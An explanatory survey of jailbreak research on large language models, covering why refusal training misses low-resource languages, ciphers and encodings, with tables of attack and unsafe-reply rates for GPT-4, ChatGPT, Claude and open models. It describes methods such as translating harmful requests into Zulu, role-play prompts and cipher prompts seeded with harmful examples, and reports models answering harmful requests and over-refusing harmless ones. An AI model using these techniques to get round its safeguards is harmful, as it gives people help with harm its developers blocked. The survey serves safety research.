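# Jailbreaks through low-resource languages, ciphers and images, and how far AI developers have closed the gaps

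## What safety training covers and what it can miss

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. From 2023 on, outside researchers showed that some jailbreaks take very little skill. Models that refused a harmful request in plain English often answered it in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training, even if many people speak it. Encoded text (a cipher, a character code or a drawing made of characters) often had the same effect, as did images sent to vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The usual explanation starts with how developers build a model, especially how much material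 they use at each stage.

### How a model comes to refuse

In the first stage, pretraining, the model practises predicting text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. Nobody teaches it to refuse anything at this stage. The collection includes many languages, computer code, character codes, and old ciphers with explanations of how they work, and the model gains some ability in whatever appears often enough.

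The second stage turns this predictor into an assistant, using far less data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which OpenAI later extended for GPT-4. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, called the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the main model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and an algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The prompts were mostly in English.

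Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, uses the same methods. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes how OpenAI told contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of prompts. (A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities and safety tests.) OpenAI also had a copy of GPT-4 use a written rubric to grade each reply as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer, and the grade contributed to the reward. To keep the model from refusing too much, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden prompts into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, then checked that GPT-4 still answered them.

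Safety training works by example, and most of GPT-4's pretraining and alignment data was in English. According to a footnote in the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also designed, built and tested its mitigations "primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view". The company had some evidence that the mitigations carried over to other languages but had not tested this robustly.

Pretraining was also mostly English, yet a model can read a language in which it does not refuse, probably because the absolute amount of data matters more than the proportion. If a language makes up one percent of the data at both stages, a pretraining set of a trillion words (an invented round number) contains ten billion words of it, plenty to learn the language from. One percent of the 31,000 prompts reported by Ouyang and colleagues is 310 prompts, of which only a fraction would concern anything harmful. The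 stages come in the same order for images. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the company pretrained its 2023 vision-language model on text and images together and then fine-tuned it with human feedback.

Developers add two further protections, safety classifiers and red-teaming. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones, but it can only catch harmful content in a form it can process. In red-teaming, staff or hired outsiders deliberately try to make a model misbehave before others do. OpenAI used prompts from its red-teamers in GPT-4's training. However, a red team without a Zulu speaker is unlikely to find out how a model behaves in Zulu.

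### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why refusal training fails. It tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposed two failure modes.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these goals conflict, for example by adding rules about the form of the reply that an ordinary refusal would break. The researchers tried this on 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 answered 3% of the prompts without the rules and 25% with them. When the researchers replaced the rules with their opposites, it answered none. The numbers are small (25% of 32 is eight prompts), but the test with opposite rules is a good control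 because it shows that the content of the rules mattered and that extra text alone did not cause the increase.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its refusal training does not. It can happen even when the model's objectives don't conflict. For example, a publisher of detective novels might offer readers an assistant and train it, with a few thousand English examples, never to reveal the murderer. The assistant can also read Finnish, because its pretraining data included some. If a reader asks in ordinary Finnish who did it, the assistant may name the murderer, because the publisher's examples did not include Finnish questions. The reader has disguised nothing and may not know that the rule exists.

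Training a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests in some languages can also change how it behaves in others. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Refusals can carry over too. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gave a small model from Meta's open Llama family refusal training in a single language, and found that English produced the best resistance across languages. After the same English training, a larger Llama model did worse than the small one in low-resource languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after safety training on high-resource languages, Google's Gemma-2-9B still answered about 1% of a multilingual set of harmful requests and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B about 6%. Qwen3-8B answered 23% of a second set.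 Leaving a language out of refusal training is therefore a risk, but its size depends on the model and the test.

Training a model against one known attack can still leave it open to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried, and they saw evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of their other methods worked. They also argued that making models larger would not by itself fix mismatched generalization and might make it worse, since refusal training would have to cover each new ability. They proposed "safety-capability parity," meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard, because a weaker filter will miss anything that only the model can read.

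Wei and colleagues called this explanation a hypothesis and said they could confirm it only indirectly without access to the companies' models and data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well. For languages, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) distinguishes gaps in refusal training from a rival explanation, that a model with little pretraining in a language may be less able to recognise a harmful request in the first place. The publisher's assistant might have learned enough Finnish to answer the question but not enough to recognise that the rule applies. More examples of refusals in Finnish would address the first problem, while the second would require more Finnish training data of every kind. Telling the two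 apart requires training data broken down by language, which outsiders do not have.

### Where a coverage gap can lie

A coverage gap is a kind of input that the model can process but the developer's training, filters or tests do not cover. It can occur in four places.

- In the training data, when refusal training contains few or no examples of that kind of input.
- In the classifiers, when the screening model cannot read what the main model can.
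- In internal testing, when nobody at the company has measured how the model behaves on such input.
- In the published results, when the developer has measured it and prints only the English figure, or only an average.

Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. A company can put a classifier that covers forty languages in front of a model trained on refusals only in English, and the product may then resist jailbreaks well until someone runs the model without the classifier. A company can also train a model on Zulu refusals without testing whether the training worked, or find and fix a problem without publishing anything about it.

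Testing only in English can hide failures in other languages, and a good English score makes this gap easy to underrate. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on variants of 200 harmful English requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the English originals but an average of 13.7% of the translated variants, so a developer who tested it only in English would have found no failures. English results can also overstate the failure rate in other languages. Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations.

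Outsiders directly see only the published results and usually learn little about the training data. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a transparency assessment of GPT-4, quotes OpenAI's statement that its report contains no further details on dataset construction. Outsiders can send requests to the finished product and tally the responses, but a response may reflect the model, a classifier or both. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in all nine language configurations of its test. That result is reassuring, but it doesn't show which part of OpenAI's work produced it. Similarly, a system card that doesn't mention a language does not prove that the developer neglected that language.

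Independent research also leans towards English, which limits how much it could make up for what developers leave out. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a significant and growing language gap in what researchers study.

### How tests count the answers

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, write it for encoded text as

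$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} V(M(e(x)))$$

where $D$ is the set of harmful requests, $e$ the encoding, $M$ the model, and $V$ a verdict that equals 1 if the reply contains harmful content and 0 otherwise. With a translation in place of the encoding, the same formula serves for languages.

Most of the difficulty is in $V$. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand, while Neuwinger and colleagues used another language model. That is the only practical way to judge replies in 60 languages, but it introduces the model's own mistakes. A success also doesn't always mean usable help, because Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer without scoring its quality or accuracy, though they thought the answers often looked informative.

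Measured success rates also depend on the number of attempts. The best single method tested by Wei and colleagues succeeded on 94% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4, and the best method with Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84%. Both figures rise to 100% if a prompt counts as broken when any one of 28 methods works. A success rate based on one attempt per request is therefore not comparable to one based on many, even for the same model and requests.

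The unsafe rate is the share of a model's answers to a test set that are judged harmful. It suits tests in which refusal is not always the right response. *All Languages Matter* (2023) uses it on a set that includes questions with no violent wording, where the model needs common sense to see that a careless answer could get someone hurt. A good reply to such a question is often a warning or a correction. Because these requests differ so much from those used to measure attack success rates, an unsafe rate of 10% and an attack success rate of 10% do not describe the same level of safety.

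A model that refuses nearly everything can score very well on either measure, so careful tests also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured it by replacing the dangerous term in their harmful prompts with a harmless one and keeping the rest of the sentence. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B both answered 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless versions and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so both over-refusal rates are probably too high. Labelling errors are less likely to explain the difference between the two models, because both were tested on the same kind of prompts.

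The line between harmless and harmful requests is open to dispute. Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decode text. Averaged over four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly reproduced 71% of innocuous passages and 46% of harmful instructions. The researchers treat the difference as over-refusal, arguing that decoding a sentence is not acting on it. But a developer might reasonably want the model to be cautious about decoding harmful instructions, and a drop in decoding accuracy is only an indirect measure of refusals.

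A model may misread a request in a language it barely knows and reply with something garbled or irrelevant. Such a reply gives no harmful help, so the attack has failed, but the model has not refused either. Wei and colleagues labelled these replies "unclear" and counted them separately. When they put the 32 prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo in a common character code, 3% of the replies were harmful, 6% were refusals and 91% were unclear. Counting the unclear replies as refusals would give a refusal rate of 97%, while counting them as harmful would give a harm rate of 94%. The model's harm rate was low because it mostly could not read the input. GPT-4 could read it, and none of its replies were unclear, but 34% were harmful.

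Low-resource languages raise the same problem. *The Language Barrier* (2024) scores harmfulness and relevance separately, and finds that models follow instructions less well in these languages, which makes their replies less relevant. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests with free-form answers often confuse safety failures with grammar failures. The refusal rate and the attack success rate therefore need not add up to 100%, and a test that reports only one does not show how many of the remaining replies were confused.

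## Harmful requests in low-resource languages

In October 2023, three groups of researchers published tests of how well refusal training carried over from English to other languages. All three found more harmful answers outside English, and one group got GPT-4 to answer more than half of the harmful requests it sent in Zulu. Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, so the figures show only how wide the gap was when researchers first measured it.

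### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public dataset, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to gpt-4-0613, the newest stable version of GPT-4 at the time, and translated the replies back into English. They added no role-play or instructions about the form of the answer, and they set the model to always pick the most likely next token, which keeps random variation small. They used the original English requests as the baseline.

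The researchers used a published taxonomy to sort the languages by how much data exists for each. About 94% of the world's languages fall into its low-resource group, and roughly 1.2 billion people speak them.

Human annotators then classified each reply as harmful, a refusal or unclear. A reply was harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or proposed at least one step toward the user's goal. It was a refusal if the model declined, tried to dissuade the user or claimed not to understand the language. The remaining replies were unclear because they were nonsense, misread the request or described something dangerous without advice on doing it. The table gives the percentage of the 520 requests with each outcome.

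| Language | Resource group | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | baseline | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Zulu | low | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | low | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | low | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |
| Bengali | middle | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Thai | middle | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 |
| Hebrew | middle | 7.12 | 91.92 | 0.96 |
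| Ukrainian | middle | 2.31 | 95.96 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | high | 6.54 | 91.92 | 1.54 |
| Arabic | high | 3.65 | 93.85 | 2.50 |
| Chinese | high | 2.69 | 95.96 | 1.35 |
| Italian | high | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the 520 requests in English and 276 in Zulu. The results for high-, mid- and low-resource languages overlap less than one might expect, although Bengali (mid-resource) came close to Guarani (low-resource), and Hindi (high-resource) drew more harmful answers than Ukrainian (mid-resource).

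Hmong's attack success rate of 28.85% makes it look much safer than Zulu, but the rate was low mostly because GPT-4 had trouble understanding the requests. It refused only 24 of the 520 Hmong requests, and two thirds of its replies were unclear. About 86% of the clear replies were harmful, against 76% in Zulu, although the clear replies are not a random sample, since the requests GPT-4 managed to read may have been the simpler ones. In Scots Gaelic, by contrast, GPT-4 gave a clear reply to most requests and refused about half of those, so its refusal training did work in Gaelic, but much less reliably than in Italian.

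In some of the unclear replies, GPT-4 only named the language or translated the request into English. In others, it repeated phrases or explained a sensitive word without giving advice, and at least once it mistook a computer "script" for a theatre script. Yong and colleagues did not determine how many of these failures came from GPT-4 and how many from a bad translation of the request. They also acknowledged that they had shown how the safeguards failed but not why.

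The researchers divided the requests into 16 topics, and the low-resource group had the highest combined success rate in all but one. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where the middle group's rate was equally high because of failures in Thai. In the low-resource languages, requests about terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation succeeded most often.

### Where the 79% comes from

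The best-known figure from the paper, 79.04%, combines results from the four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues counted a request as a success if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of them, which happened for 411 of the 520 requests. The figure is therefore the success rate of an attacker who tries all four languages and keeps whichever answer works.

To see how much the extra attempts could add, suppose that success in one language gave no hint about success in another. A request would then fail in all four with a probability equal to the product of the four failure rates, and the combined success rate would be

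$$1 - (1-0.5308)(1-0.4308)(1-0.2885)(1-0.1596) \approx 0.84$$

or 84%. At the other extreme, if every request that worked in Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani had also worked in Zulu, the combined rate would be no higher than Zulu's 53%. The real figure is much nearer to 84%, which means that the four languages failed on rather different requests. Translation may explain some of this, since a request that came out garbled in Hmong could have come out well in Zulu.

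The same rule also raises the rates for the other groups, to 21.92% for the four middle languages and 10.96% for the four high-resource ones. Averaging the single-language rates instead gives about 35% for the low-resource group and 3.4% for the high-resource group. The counting rule does not create the gap between the groups, which is tenfold with averaging and sevenfold with the combined rule. But the 79% figure does not apply to someone who asks once in Zulu, where the success rate is 53%.

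The number of attempts also affects the paper's claim that translation is on par with, or better than, the best jailbreaks of the time. Yong and colleagues tried four known jailbreaks on the same requests. The most successful, a popular role-play prompt in English, worked on 55.77% of them, slightly more than Zulu and well below the combined 79%. So translation was about as good as the best of these methods with one attempt, and better only with four. The other three worked on between 0.19% and 11.92% of requests, and the researchers suggested that OpenAI might already have added safeguards against them.

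### Accidental and deliberate misuse

The GPT-4 experiment used machine translation and requests that only someone with bad intentions would make. But most people who write to a chatbot in Bengali are ordinary speakers of the language. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats such users as a separate case. In one of its examples, ChatGPT answered a question about self-harm safely in English and Chinese but produced unsafe content in Thai and Swahili.

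"Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models" began with a pilot that used 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, machine-translated into 30 languages. On average, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones. Because 15 prompts are very few, the researchers then built MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, 300 of them from a red-teaming collection that Anthropic had released. Native speakers translated the requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample.

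The researchers tested the set on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) and the same version of GPT-4 that Yong, Menghini and Bach used. They machine-translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid meant incoherent or irrelevant. In the pilot, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

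In the accidental case, the translated request stood alone. These are the unsafe rates in percent:

| Language | Resource group | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | baseline | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | high | 2.22 | 3.49 |
| Italian | high | 2.86 | 2.54 |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.94 | 4.76 |
| Arabic | middle | 6.03 | 3.49 |
| Korean | middle | 9.84 | 3.81 |
| Thai | middle | 18.10 | 5.08 |
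| Bengali | low | 28.25 | 12.70 |
| Swahili | low | 7.94 | 6.35 |
| Javanese | low | 8.57 | 11.43 |

ChatGPT averaged 14.92% in low-resource languages and 4.34% in high-resource languages. GPT-4 averaged 10.16% and 3.60%. Deng and colleagues concluded from these figures that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to run into harmful content.

For ChatGPT, that conclusion depends heavily on Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average drops to 8.3%, below the middle group's 11.32%, and ChatGPT did no worse in Swahili than in Vietnamese. GPT-4's pattern holds without Bengali, as its average for Swahili and Javanese alone is 8.9%, more than twice the rate of either other group. "About three times" is a fair description of these results, but with only three languages in each group, it is a weak basis for predicting the rate in an untested language.

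The two papers also define "low-resource" differently. Deng and colleagues used the term for languages that made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Bengali falls below that threshold despite having about 285 million native speakers, but Yong, Menghini and Bach put it in their middle group. The different definitions largely explain why GPT-4's unsafe rate in low-resource languages is 10% in Deng and colleagues' paper, while success rates range from 16% to 53% in the other. For the five languages that both papers tested, GPT-4's rates differ by less than six percentage points. In Bengali, they are 12.70% and 13.27%.

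Translation quality made little difference. Replacing the native speakers' translations with machine translations raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate across the nine languages from 10.19% to 11.15%. Clumsy machine wording therefore doesn't explain the failures, at least in these languages, and an attacker would not have needed to know any of the languages. An attacker who tried all nine would have obtained unsafe content from ChatGPT for 44.76% of the requests and from GPT-4 for 27.30%.

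To test deliberate misuse, Deng and colleagues combined each translated request with the same English role-play prompt that Yong, Menghini and Bach had used for comparison. With English requests, the unsafe rate was 72.06% for ChatGPT and 28.25% for GPT-4. With requests in the other nine languages, the averages were 80.92% and 40.71%. With this prompt, the amount of data available in a language made little difference to GPT-4's unsafe rate, which was 40.21% for high-resource languages and 44.76% for low-resource ones. The researchers suspected that the role-play prompt dominated the model's behaviour.

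They then translated the role-play prompt as well, and ChatGPT's average fell to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They think ChatGPT did not fully understand the prompt in those languages, in which case its weakness in them acted as an accidental safeguard.

The role-play results also show why comparing success rates across papers is risky. In English, the same prompt with the same version of GPT-4 succeeded on 55.77% of AdvBench requests but 28.25% of MultiJail requests. The choice of requests (and perhaps the labelling) can evidently double a success rate, so the close match in Bengali may be partly coincidence.

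Deng and colleagues found some evidence about causes by testing three open models. Meta's Llama-2-Chat had an unsafe rate of only 1.69% in the low-resource languages, but a third of its replies were invalid, so the researchers declined to call it safe. SeaLLM-v2 was more informative because its developers had built it for Southeast Asian languages. It had lower unsafe rates than GPT-4 in all three of the test languages it covered, with 2.86% in Vietnamese, 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese. In Bengali and Swahili, which it did not cover, its unsafe rates were 26.03% and 30.48%.

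This is consistent with a coverage gap, since safety improved in the languages the developers had worked on. But SeaLLM-v2 had received both extra pretraining and fine-tuning in those languages, so it's unclear which of the two helped. Deng and colleagues also lowered ChatGPT's unsafe rates by fine-tuning it on translated safety examples.

### Failures in widely spoken languages

XSafety, the test set from *All Languages Matter*, covers ten widely spoken languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Japanese and German. Each language has 2,800 items, 200 for each of 14 safety problems, including insults, privacy and attempts to override the user's original question. Most items come from a Chinese safety test, from which the researchers removed material tied to Chinese culture. Professional translators corrected machine translations in two rounds, changing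 15.5% of them in the first and 3.4% in the second.

ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other nine languages. Bengali was again the worst, at 37.4%, followed by Japanese at 21.0% and Hindi at 18.3%. The rate for Google's PaLM-2 rose from 10.3% in English to an average of 18.7% in the other languages. Llama-2-Chat's rose from 14.6% to 23.6%, counting only the languages it supported, and that of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations, rose from 6.0% to 33.4%.

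ChatGPT's unsafe rate was more than nine percentage points lower than PaLM-2's in English, but less than three points lower on average in the other languages. In Bengali, PaLM-2 had a considerably lower rate than ChatGPT, at 21.9%. A company that relied on the English results to choose between them for customers in Bangladesh would have picked the less safe model in Bengali.

Pretraining data explains these results only in part. ChatGPT's data mix isn't public, so *All Languages Matter* uses the mix for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a rough guide. Bengali made up less than 0.01% of it, which fits ChatGPT's poor result. But German had a larger share than Chinese (1.47% versus 0.10%), and ChatGPT's unsafe rate was still higher in German (14.7% versus 8.1%). Something else must have mattered too, perhaps the languages in OpenAI's fine-tuning data or the Chinese origin of most of the test.

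Some of the unsafe answers were also wrong answers rather than failures to refuse. ChatGPT did worst on XSafety's commonsense questions, which are multiple-choice, and a model can get these wrong in Bengali because it knows too little in that language. The results are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT was less safe outside English, but weaker evidence that refusal training was the reason.

The choice of judge is another weak point. Apart from the multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT labelled all the replies, including its own, after machine translation into English. Human annotators agreed with 88.5% of its labels in a sample of 1,400 covering all ten languages. That error rate would be worrying if the effect were only a few points, so two people also labelled 4,000 replies from ChatGPT and Llama-2-Chat in eight languages. The gap remained under these human labels, with ChatGPT's unsafe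 rate at 2.3% in English and between 5.8% (Chinese) and 10.6% (Japanese) in the other languages. Bengali was not among the eight, so its 37.4% has been checked less than the rest.

### Whether the answers were any use

A model that barely knows a language may not be able to use it well enough to help anyone do harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to the GPT-4 experiment in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Yong, Menghini and Bach had printed the opening of a Scots Gaelic answer that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found that GPT-4's answers were generally empty or incoherent, and that the full replies contained no usable information about explosives.

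They argued that most jailbreak research measures whether a model is willing to answer and neglects whether it is able to. Their own score combines the two:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1. An incoherent answer gets an overall score of 0, the same as a refusal.

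Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, including translation into low-resource languages. Some earlier studies had counted successes by searching replies for refusal phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, this method scored the jailbreaks an average of 0.48 higher than the human raters did.

They then tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. They used Dolphin, an open model trained to drop its safety behaviour, because a poor answer from an ordinary model might reflect reluctance rather than reduced ability. Dolphin was willing to answer without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality could be attributed to reduced ability. Across 37 jailbreaks, those that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o showed the same tendency on harmless exam questions. This trend covers jailbreaks in general,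 and the result for any one language could differ.

The GPT-4 paper's annotators required at least one applicable step or clear encouragement to count a reply as a success, which is why two thirds of the Hmong and Guarani replies were labelled unclear. Souly and colleagues are therefore wrong to list it among the papers that count any answer short of an explicit refusal as a success. But a reply can contain one applicable step and still be of no practical use, as the attempt to reproduce the Gaelic answer suggests. Souly and colleagues also point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. That repetition gives one subject too much weight, but 5% of the set can't account for a rise in the success rate from 1% in English to 53% in Zulu.

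Yong and colleagues had reported that many of the low-resource replies were coherent, on topic and harmful once translated back. Answers to the English role-play prompt were more detailed and used more technical vocabulary, probably because GPT-4 writes better in English. They based this comparison on reading the answers, without scoring them. The two papers disagree about how often the low-resource answers made sense, but both found them worse than what a good English jailbreak could get. Although the 79% is a reasonable measure of how often GPT-4 failed to refuse, it is therefore a poor measure of how much its answers would have helped a bomb-maker.

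Answer quality matters less for other kinds of harm. Even a short, clumsy reply can harm someone in distress who asks about self-harm. Misinformation, one of the three topics with the highest success rates, doesn't need technical detail either.

A model's poor command of a language also limits misuse only until the model improves. If a developer improves a model's Zulu without improving its refusals in Zulu, the harmful answers become more useful. The closest evidence on later models comes from *Speak Easy* (2025), which scored GPT-4o's answers in languages at several resource levels. Answers in lower-resource languages were less actionable than those in English but about equally informative. This suggests the quality gap had narrowed, though the study did not compare GPT-4o with an older model on the same requests.

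Better language skills can also help a model recognise a harmful request. The MultiJail results offer a rough test of this, because they compare ChatGPT with the more capable GPT-4. GPT-4's unsafe rate was less than half of ChatGPT's in Bengali and also lower in Swahili, but slightly higher in Javanese. OpenAI had trained the two models differently for safety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language ability. It is still evidence against a simple rule that a model becomes more dangerous in a language as it learns it.

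Small models still get some accidental protection from failing to understand requests in lower-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They understood 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Their average harm rate fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages.

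### Disclosure and later results

Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. They released the full method because it was so simple that, in their view, anyone determined to get around the safeguards would have found it anyway. ITPro's trade-press article about the paper, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI had not responded to the outlet's request for comment by the time of publication. A summary on the news aggregator Best of AI reports that OpenAI acknowledged the paper and agreed to consider it, but that it was unclear whether the company was working on the problem. That account is secondhand, but it is a reason not to conclude that OpenAI ignored the researchers.

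Translation alone has since become much less effective. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which tested models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, concludes that translating a harmful request into a low-resource language is no longer an effective way past the safeguards on its own. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) translated a different set of harmful requests into MultiJail's nine languages and found that, with translation alone, the harmfulness scores of the three models it tested were "not high to begin with".

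## Ciphers, encodings and ASCII art

Encoded text can fall outside refusal training just as a low-resource language can. However, ordinary users are unlikely to run into harmful answers in Morse code, as Bengali speakers might in Bengali, because no community uses it as an everyday language. The number of codes is also unlimited, since anyone can invent a new one in a few minutes. But a short program can convert English requests into a code and back without error, so developers can produce training and test material at almost no cost.

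A code works as a jailbreak only if the model can read it. Maskey and colleagues gave five models harmless passages in nine kinds of cipher and encryption, and scored how closely each decoded passage matched the original (1 is a perfect match). These are the scores for the four that they rated easy:

| Code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Large | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
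| Caesar cipher | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Morse code | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Atbash cipher | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Bacon's cipher | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bacon's cipher is simple for a person with the key, but it is rare in pretraining text and makes a passage almost eight times as long for the model. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models can decode only the methods that occur in their pretraining data. A good score may partly reflect guessing, because a model that has decoded half a sentence can often predict the rest. To check for this, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) added strings of random characters to its decoding test.

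Reading a code is also easier for a model than working in it. According to *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025), GPT-4 solved only 3.5% of a set of maths problems in the Atbash cipher. The paper uses encoding as a defence, because a model is less likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document if the software encodes the text first.

A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable to encoded prompts. In a test by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 could read Base64, a character code that programmers use every day, but GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful prompts written in Base64, and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. When the prompts were in another simple cipher, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's were unclear. The researchers warned that a later model might learn to read that cipher too, which would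 open a new coverage gap.

### The CipherChat experiment

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) examined whether safety training in natural language carries over to ciphers. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in Chinese and English, using 199 queries from each of 11 safety domains, including crime, privacy, insults and mental health. The queries came from a Chinese safety benchmark.

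In the CipherChat method, a prompt told the model to communicate in a cipher, explained the cipher, and gave three encoded examples, each pairing a query with a harmful answer. A program then decoded the model's replies, and GPT-4 judged whether they were unsafe. GPT-4's verdicts on the crime queries matched those of human annotators 96.3% of the time.

The most effective English code overall was ASCII, which represents each character as a number. With it, the average unsafe rate across the 11 domains was 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for GPT-4. With the most effective Chinese code, the rates were 17.4% and 45.2%, respectively.

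These figures are rates of unsafe replies, and many of the queries did not ask for help with anything harmful, so the 72.1% does not mean that GPT-4 gave criminals usable help with 72% of their requests. Some queries came from users who said they had lost hope. Another asked whether long phone use damages eyesight, and the unsafe outputs printed in the paper include a reply mocking that user. Nearly all replies were unsafe in the domains of insults, unfairness and mental health, probably in part because the model was copying the tone of the examples.

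Most of the difference between the two models' unsafe rates in ASCII seems to come from how well they can use the code. Annotators checked 50 replies from each model to the crime queries and found that 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were readable, meaning natural and relevant, compared with all of GPT-4's. Across the full set of crime queries, 37.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 68.3% of GPT-4's were unsafe. If nearly all the unsafe replies were readable, about 78% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's readable replies were unsafe (37.2 divided by 48), against 68% of GPT-4's. This estimate is rough because the readable share comes from only 50 replies, but it gives no evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more cautious. GPT-3.5 Turbo also completed only 37% of 100 harmless instructions in the same code, compared with 98% for GPT-4.

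GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no readable replies in Morse code or the Caesar cipher. GPT-4's replies were readable 86% of the time in Morse code and 94% in the Caesar cipher, and its unsafe rates on the crime queries were 55.3% and 73.4%, respectively.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models generally respond less safely in cipher. That fits the two OpenAI models, but Anthropic's Claude 2, which they also tested, is a counterexample. It gave readable replies to 96% of the crime queries in ASCII, and none of them was unsafe. A model must therefore be able to read a code to fail in this way, but it may still respond safely when it can.

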